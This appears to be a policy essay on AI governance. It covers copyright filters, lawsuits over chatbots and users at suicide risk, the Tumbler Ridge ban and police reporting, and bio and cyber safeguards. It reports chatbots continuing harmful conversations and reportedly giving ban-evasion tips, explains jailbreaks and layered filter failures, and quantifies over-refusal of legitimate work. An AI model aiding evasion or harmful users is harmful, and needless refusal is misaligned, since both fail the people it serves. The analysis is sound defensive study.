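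Even if Midjourney won on this point, it would still face the claim that it does the copying itself, whereas Cox only carried files between its customers and made none of them. The latest order, from 29 September 2026, approved a procedure for giving the studios' lawyers access to training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), an item on a site that tracks these cases. Under the procedure, all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of Midjourney's model will be copied into storage that those lawyers control. The court has not yet ruled on whether the outputs infringe.

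### Anthropic's lyric filters

Music publishers including Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic because Claude reproduced their lyrics for users. Part of the dispute ended in an agreement that resembles a notice procedure for a model. Anthropic promised to keep its existing filters on Claude's replies and may change them only in ways that don't materially weaken them (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools*). Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing.

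If the publishers find lyrics getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and answer in writing. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute* quotes the terms, which require Anthropic to explain when and how it will fix the problem or state that it will not. Because there is no file to take down, Anthropic would have to fix the filter, which may stop many later replies at once, whereas each YouTube notice removed one copy.

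The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic could train on the lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar it from doing so during the case (Brittain, 2025). In October she let the publishers pursue a claim that Anthropic had contributed to its users' infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), she accepted that the filters supported this claim, since software that checks for lyrics could have alerted Anthropic that Claude was producing them.

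This gives AI companies an awkward incentive not to look, since a company that never looked would have been harder to accuse of knowing. But *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* notes that courts have counted adequate safeguards in favour of fair use, and the Cox decision has since made knowledge alone a weaker ground for liability. A developer is probably still better off with filters.

Both sides have now asked for judgment without a trial. The publishers say that Claude returned the lyrics of all 499 songs in the suit when their investigators asked for them, and produced some lyrics for dozens of less direct requests. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that models should not output copyrighted content. Anthropic answers that training on the lyrics, among billions of other works, was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors'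 *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

The publishers' examples of indirect requests matter most for that second point. A user who asks for something else and receives a song's chorus has not chosen what to copy, as a user who requests that song's lyrics has, and it is hard to see who made the copy if the developer did not. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers also argue that if Anthropic has no particular need for their lyrics, as it says, it has no excuse for taking them.

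At a hearing in late October 2026, Judge Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported. In early November, a judge dismissed the publishers' second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed them to amend it, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

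In two earlier American cases, judges found in 2025 that training can be fair use, with limits, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors had shown that the models would reproduce much of their books. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors concerned books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries, not what Claude wrote.

### Whether the owners will get a shared list

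None of these disputes has produced a shared register that every AI company could check, as platforms check NCMEC's list. Each arrangement covers one developer and one group of copyright owners. Disney's licence covered Disney's characters, and Anthropic's agreement provides a notice procedure for the publishers who sued.

A register of texts would be the easiest to build. Owners could supply fingerprints of books and lyrics without handing over the works, and a developer could check each long reply against the fingerprints. Collecting societies such as GEMA are obvious candidates to run the register, because they already keep records of who owns which song. At present, though, GEMA is seeking licence fees for training, for outputs and for what users do with the outputs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

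To block copyrighted characters, developers would need reference pictures, a classifier that works on every character, and a way to decide who owns a figure that several artists have redrawn. They would also have to agree on how closely a picture can resemble a character, and a court may disagree with them about individual pictures.

An illustrator with one character and no agent would probably be the last to get protection. Altman promised to apply the same standard to every rights holder, but those who heard early that they should opt out of Sora were clients of studios and talent agencies. A register that only large owners could join would repeat YouTube's division between Content ID users and everyone else. Opening it to everyone would let in false claims like the one over NASA's Mars footage, and a false entry could stop a model from drawing something nobody owns.

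## Chatbots and users at risk of suicide or violence

Outsiders have no simple test for whether a chatbot is harming someone who is thinking of suicide or violence, because the harm can build up over months of private conversation. Music publishers, by contrast, could check whether Claude repeated their lyrics by asking it for them. Private conversations have no audience to report the danger, so it may stay hidden if the company's software misses it, or flags it and nobody acts.

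Sewell Setzer, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, says his mental health declined severely soon afterwards, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He killed himself in 2024, moments after a last exchange with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, according to her complaint.

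### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google, which had since rehired them. Her claims included wrongful death and product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on free speech grounds. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* sets out two of their arguments. The first was that courts had consistently thrown out claims that blamed a media company's speech for a young person's suicide or violence. The second was that a court order making Character.AI change how its chatbots talk would violate users' right to receive speech.

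On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM", meaning a large language model, should count as speech, according to Brittain's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) overstates her ruling. According to Value The Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, she said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it.

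She also had to decide whether an app is a product. Product liability law lets someone who falls from a badly made ladder sue the manufacturer, but it generally doesn't let a reader sue a publisher over harmful ideas in a book. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". Failing to check a user's age is clearly a defect in the app, while a single sad or romantic sentence is probably an expression within it. Garcia's complaint that the chatbots presented themselves as real people is harder to classify, because the company designs a chatbot largely by shaping what it will say.

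In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free speech group FIRE called the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory and noted that defendants have no automatic right to appeal at that stage. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits. He thought early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or that such suits might eventually destroy the AI industry.

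No appeals court ruled on the matter. On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants also settled four other cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but are not required to.

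### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT for homework before he began telling it about his suicidal thoughts. After his death, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, they claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users.

The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the parents' lawyers, says in *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI's software began flagging his account for self-harm ten times as often, but ChatGPT kept talking to him.

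OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. The company said his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

Both accounts can be true. If ChatGPT suggested help 100 times, it detected the danger each time and the conversation still continued. That is a serious weakness in a safeguard that consists only of a message. This doesn't prove that the conversations caused his death, which is hard to establish for someone who was already at risk.

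California's courts have since grouped many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a coordinated proceeding. The cases also involve violence against others. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself continue its suit against OpenAI, even though the mother's estate was already suing in state court, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

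### Over a million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *OpenAI Data Shows 560,000 ChatGPT Users Flag Signs of Psychosis Every Week* (Vaswani, 2026) puts this at about 560,000 people, which implies 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

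The estimate is OpenAI's own, and small errors matter because the behaviour is so rare. If the method wrongly counted one in every 2,000 other users, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. The method would also miss people who never say plainly what they are planning. The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, since people in distress may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is available to talk.

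Even so, OpenAI could not easily have people read all these conversations. Reading 1.2 million conversations a week at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or 2,500 people working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with reviewing disturbing messages. Most users at risk will therefore get only the software's response.

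### Crisis messages, parents and age

When the model or a classifier detects talk of suicide, the chatbot usually expresses concern and gives a helpline number. OpenAI promised in February 2026 to make these referrals specific to the user's country or region.

OpenAI also added parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Parents can link their account to a teenager's and restrict how ChatGPT behaves. This helps only if the parent knows that the child uses ChatGPT and the child accepts the link. Age estimation software predicts whether a user is under 18 and, if so, applies stricter rules without the family having to do anything. It will sometimes treat an adult as a child and will miss some teenagers who write like adults.

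Lawmakers have begun to require some of these measures. California's law on companion chatbots, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. As signed, it also lets people harmed by a violation sue, and requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will count the messages a company sent, not the people who called the helpline.

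Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems. The act would settle by statute whether that law covers them, a question Conway answered only in part.

*Bill C-34* (2026), which the Canadian government introduced on 10 June, is stricter about how a chatbot must respond in a crisis. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation, then direct the user to a service that is open at that moment and lets them talk to a person. Giving a helpline number and continuing the conversation would probably not be enough.

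An interruption could also drive away the people it is meant to help. If a chatbot stops talking to a woman because she mentions that she felt suicidal ten years ago, she may learn not to bring it up. Anthropic's advisers at ThroughLine had recommended discussing suicidal feelings with users. The bill leaves companies to work out how to interrupt someone without abandoning them.

There is little independent evidence on which approach works. Outsiders can test whether a chatbot gives a helpline number in response to a single alarming message. But the plaintiffs describe failures that developed over months, and testing for those requires either very long simulated conversations or access to real ones, which the companies keep private for good reasons. OpenAI has described its own tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Without comparable outside tests, the public learns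 about failures mainly when someone dies and the family recovers the chat history.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before killing herself. Five of the victims were pupils at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not call the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the company's threshold for doing so. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports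 that some employees had disagreed and urged the company to alert the Canadian authorities.

The ban didn't stop the attacker from using ChatGPT. OpenAI has software that looks for banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's conversations. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says the chatbot reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that Mother Jones did not disclose its sources. Its account therefore calls for more caution than OpenAI's letter, in which the company admits embarrassing facts about itself.

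An account ban on a platform removes the abuser's audience, but banning someone from a chatbot removes only one of their sources of help and conversation. A dangerous person is just as dangerous after the ban, and the company can no longer see what they write unless it recognises their next account.

### Whether companies should have to call the police

OpenAI said in its letter that it had made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact with Canadian police and better detection of users who return after a ban.

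Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would also review old flagged cases under the new standard. OpenAI did not confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

Giansante's main objection is that all of this is voluntary. Banks must report transactions that suggest money laundering, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. She argues that a company that sets its own threshold, and faces no penalty for getting it wrong, will tend to do nothing.

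In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argued against a duty to report. He warned that a low threshold could send police to the homes of people who had done nothing. If chatbot companies had to monitor and report what people write in private, he saw no clear reason to exempt email, text messages or documents stored online. He agreed that reporting the attacker would have been better in hindsight, but wanted the law to start by making companies publish their standards and the number of reports they make. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy shares the privacy concern and would rather regulate how companies design chatbots.

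A hypothetical example illustrates Geist's worry about thresholds. Suppose 800 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning a serious attack. If software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, it will flag 720 real planners and about 80,000 innocent people, including novelists, history students and people venting about an ex. A duty to report every flag would swamp the police. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but someone still has to decide how certain they must be to report a user, as OpenAI's reviewers did in June 2025.

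The bank comparison is also weaker than it looks because a bank reports a transaction that took place, while a chatbot company would often have to guess how serious a sentence is. The law already requires companies to report child abuse images, and OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. But those images are themselves illegal, whereas a violent sentence in a private chat usually isn't.

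In spring 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in the car park of her gym. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported them to the FBI, which passed them to the local sheriff. Detectives compared them with messages he had sent the woman, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

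The report may have saved a life. The man had already frightened the woman enough that she broke up with him by telephone. His false claim about the guns shows how hard it is to judge a threat from a chat alone. In this case the police also had her account and his messages to her.

American law allows a company to disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require it to. According to Huxiu, OpenAI reports threats against other people but not threats of self-harm. A reporting duty modelled on that policy would not have helped Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine. Extending the duty to suicide would send police to people in crisis, and some of them would stop confiding in anyone.

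OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), so nobody outside the company can tell whether the new criteria raised the number or how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

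At the same time, the company announced that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the weapons used in them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, and may end conversations with people who fixate on violence. OpenAI is also working on applying the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without signs of violent intent. The limits will make ChatGPT less useful to a historian researching a massacre, and the same facts will remain available elsewhere online, but OpenAI evidently thinks the limits are still worthwhile.

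Bill C-34 doesn't create a duty to report either. It requires chatbot operators to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria they use, "if any", for notifying the police, how many times they did so, and the circumstances of each notification. The public version of this information must leave out the circumstances, to protect investigations. This is close to what Geist proposed. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill had not passed by 19 November 2026, when experts were still urging members of parliament to hurry, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

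### Nine states against OpenAI

Kentucky became the first American state to sue a chatbot company when it sued Character Technologies early in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable for what the state calls his reckless and wilful conduct. Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) followed on 14 October.

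The eight states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise the main charge as deception. The states say OpenAI told parents and others that ChatGPT was safe when it was not, and cite the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over as one example. They accuse the company of assisting with suicide and violence or failing to discourage them, encouraging delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. They also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and made its models flattering and human-like to keep people using them.

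A state that sues over deceptive marketing avoids the hardest part of the Raine case, where the parents have to connect ChatGPT to one boy's death. The state can focus on what OpenAI promised and what it knew, and use the deaths as evidence that the promises were false. The complaints cite warnings from whistleblowers for that purpose. These are allegations, and even if OpenAI knew of a risk, that alone would not make every statement it made about safety misleading.

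Courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims in parallel, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, so they could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

### Who wrote the words

Facebook would normally invoke Section 230 when sued over harmful posts, because its users wrote the posts. OpenAI would have a harder time using that defense for a ChatGPT reply, because its own model wrote the reply.

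Human authors also learn from books and are still responsible for what they write, which weakens any argument by OpenAI that it isn't responsible because its model learned from other people's text. Users do steer the conversation, and that may matter when a court decides who was at fault. But information can have more than one provider under Section 230, so a user's part in the conversation would not stop OpenAI from being a provider too. OpenAI would have a better argument when ChatGPT quotes a web page word for word.

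Lawyers suing OpenAI on behalf of victims of a Florida shooting expect the company to claim immunity under Section 230, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. In its public reply to the suit, OpenAI instead said that ChatGPT had given information widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

Section 230 has also become less useful to social media platforms. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million and a California jury awarded $6 million in cases about social media's harm to minors. The plaintiffs had argued that the platforms' design, not users' posts, caused the harm. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* predicts that the same theory will work against AI companies and says that courts have already rejected the argument that chatbots are services, not products.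 If that claim rests on *Garcia*, it is overstated, because one trial judge made that ruling at an early stage and only on defects in the app.

The states' deception claims mostly avoid Section 230. Even if a court held that nobody could sue over ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI would still be responsible for what it told parents about those replies.

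## Filters against biological and cyber misuse

AI developers try to prevent the use of their models for biological weapons and major cyberattacks before the first case, because a single success could do enormous damage. Courts, by contrast, usually deal with harm from chatbots after somebody has been hurt. Developers test what each new model can do and use the results to decide how tightly to guard it.

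### Capability thresholds

OpenAI first published the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous AI capabilities, in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework sets capability levels for each risk the company tracks. These risks now include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" or "Critical" level needs stronger safeguards.

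OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, rates a model High for biological risk if it could help a novice work with a known pathogen, and Critical if it could help an expert create a new one. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model at that level. The company then had to guard the model internally too, so it encrypted the model's files and paused any internal work that did not meet the new controls.

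GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic handles the same problem by selling one model in two forms. In June, it released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026). It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards, first to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same split for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

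These rules depend on a model's measured abilities, so a developer can write them before anyone has misused the model. But the developer also chooses the thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership approved Astra's release based on an internal report, and the public has only a summary because the full version could help attackers.

### What happens to a risky request

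If a doctoral student asks Astra why her experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing, the model may refuse, because OpenAI trained it to turn down dangerous requests. If it doesn't, a fast classifier detects that the conversation concerns biology and passes it to a slower model, which checks whether the reply falls into a forbidden category and can block it.

OpenAI also uses classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply until a separate check judges it. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each one. A list of known abuse images, by contrast, works just as well after a company changes its software.

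The student has done nothing wrong, but she will probably not get her answer. OpenAI lists troubleshooting that kind of experiment among its examples of help it restricts, because the same advice could serve someone with worse intentions. The closest thing she has to an appeal is for her university to apply to Trusted Access for Biology Research, a programme that allows vetted organisations to do some of this work while still monitoring them.

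If an account keeps making risky requests, OpenAI may review it with software and sometimes by hand. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, make the model refuse more requests, or ban the user. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the business's other customers.

Account monitoring requires records. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic requires Fable users to let it keep their data for 30 days. A company whose contracts forbid this cannot use Fable.

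### What caution costs

The restrictions affect security professionals most, because they often have to attack a system to find out whether it is safe. OpenAI tested how much of this work Astra would do for ordinary users and for members of Daybreak Blue, its vetted programme for defenders.

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
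| Authorised mock attacks | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

The difference is so large that an independent tester without access to the programme is practically using a different product. OpenAI first opened the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue.

The filters can also interrupt people who have nothing to do with security. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might wrongly flag ordinary work and slow or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In biology, Anthropic passes flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get a reply. However, Mowshowitz describes the range of questions that trigger the switch as "sometimes comically" broad.

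SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. In OpenAI's own test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts. The two tests used different questions, and SecureBio probably wants refusals in some cases that OpenAI's rules allow, so neither test gives the true error rate.

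### One miss in a thousand

If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, and each request has the same independent chance of getting through, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that the filter stops every attempt is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

If a filter misses a share *p* of attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

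| Share of attempts the filter misses | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts down to 1%, the filter may miss only one attempt in 100,000.

The same miss rate would satisfy a record label. If Content ID overlooks one in every 1,000 pirated copies of a song, the label still collects the money from the other 999 and can claim the missed copy when somebody finds it. Its loss is proportional to the number of misses, so an average describes it well. But an average such as Facebook's prevalence would hide a case in which a single AI reply that got past the filter did all the harm.

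In OpenAI's hardest test, automated attackers talk to the model over several turns and change their approach, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of *n* attempts. Many of the company's other figures are averages. On a fixed set of hostile cyber prompts, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but if ten such attempts were independent, there would be a 59% chance of at least one getting past Astra. OpenAI ran this test without its other filters, which exist partly to catch what the model fails to refuse.

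### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that the result of one attempt does not change the next one's chance of success. In practice it usually does, sometimes in ways that help the filter.

If a filter always treats the same request the same way, sending it 1,000 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once, and the chance stays at 0.1%. If each attempt instead has an independent 0.1% chance, closing the account after 20 attempts limits the total chance to about 2%. That rises to 18% if the person makes 20 attempts on each of nine more accounts.

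The risk also depends on how many times an attacker must get past the filter. OpenAI says it worries less about a single reply that slips through in biology, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If an attacker needed ten such replies and the filter missed one attempt in 1,000, the chance of getting all ten in 1,000 independent attempts would be about one in nine million.

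That number is reassuring only if the slips are unconnected. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned. Anyone who found one would need to be lucky only once instead of ten times, and could share it with others. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them expensive to find. One part of its automated search for them used about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and OpenAI says it has put defences against them in place. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

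A second layer of defence helps less when it fails on the same requests as the first. If the model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 50 and a separate monitor misses one in 20 of those answers, only one in 1,000 gets through. If the monitor misses all of them, the rate stays at one in 50. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

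When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, an early version with its classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of a set of dangerous biology requests, although earlier models had refused them all (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Versions with every safeguard on still refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

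An ordinary user would never have noticed this failure, because the other layer compensated for it. The testers found it only because OpenAI let them switch that layer off. Outside researchers who test Content ID have no such access. The case also shows that safeguards can get worse from one model to the next, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models resisted some jailbreaks less well before it adjusted their refusals.

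### Novices in a laboratory

This effort assumes that a model's help would make a real difference to an attacker. Models beat experts on many written tests of biology, but these tests do not measure whether a beginner can do the laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the filters cannot explain the result.

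Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without it) and tended to get further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

This result doesn't rule out that AI helps, because so few people finished that a single success more or less would have changed the comparison. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time. When they pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore possible and a very large one unlikely, at least for these people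 and these models.

The models are now more than a year old. The participants were beginners, so the trial has no bearing on OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns experts. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder with or without AI.

### A simulated company network

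The evidence of danger is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself, without anyone skilled in laboratory work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can break into them.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model failed another simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office systems.

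AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to reassess their defences (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI admitted that the speed of progress had caught it off guard (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

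AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the filters have to block, not what the public can get from ChatGPT. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so a well-run company would be a harder target. In tests the security firm Irregular ran for OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never broke into a fully hardened target.

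Even with those reservations, the results make the filters more important. A leaky filter matters more when the model can break into a company network by itself, because someone who gets past its safeguards may not need to know much about hacking.

### Open weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the filters and bans, so the error arithmetic no longer applies. The developer can fix its own copy of the model, but not the copies people have already downloaded. By contrast, if OpenAI learns of a jailbreak, it can change ChatGPT's filters for every user within days. People who download an open-weight model can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into it, which AISI describes as often easy to reverse.

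In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed ones. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered its tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap holds, open models would match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps closed ones have made since April.

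There are still good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. A small firm can adapt one to its own work and pay only for the computing. AISI estimated that a long cyber test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safety researchers, including AISI's, need the weights for some experiments. The doctoral student whom Astra turned away could ask an open model, and a security tester outside Daybreak Blue could use one to check a client's network.

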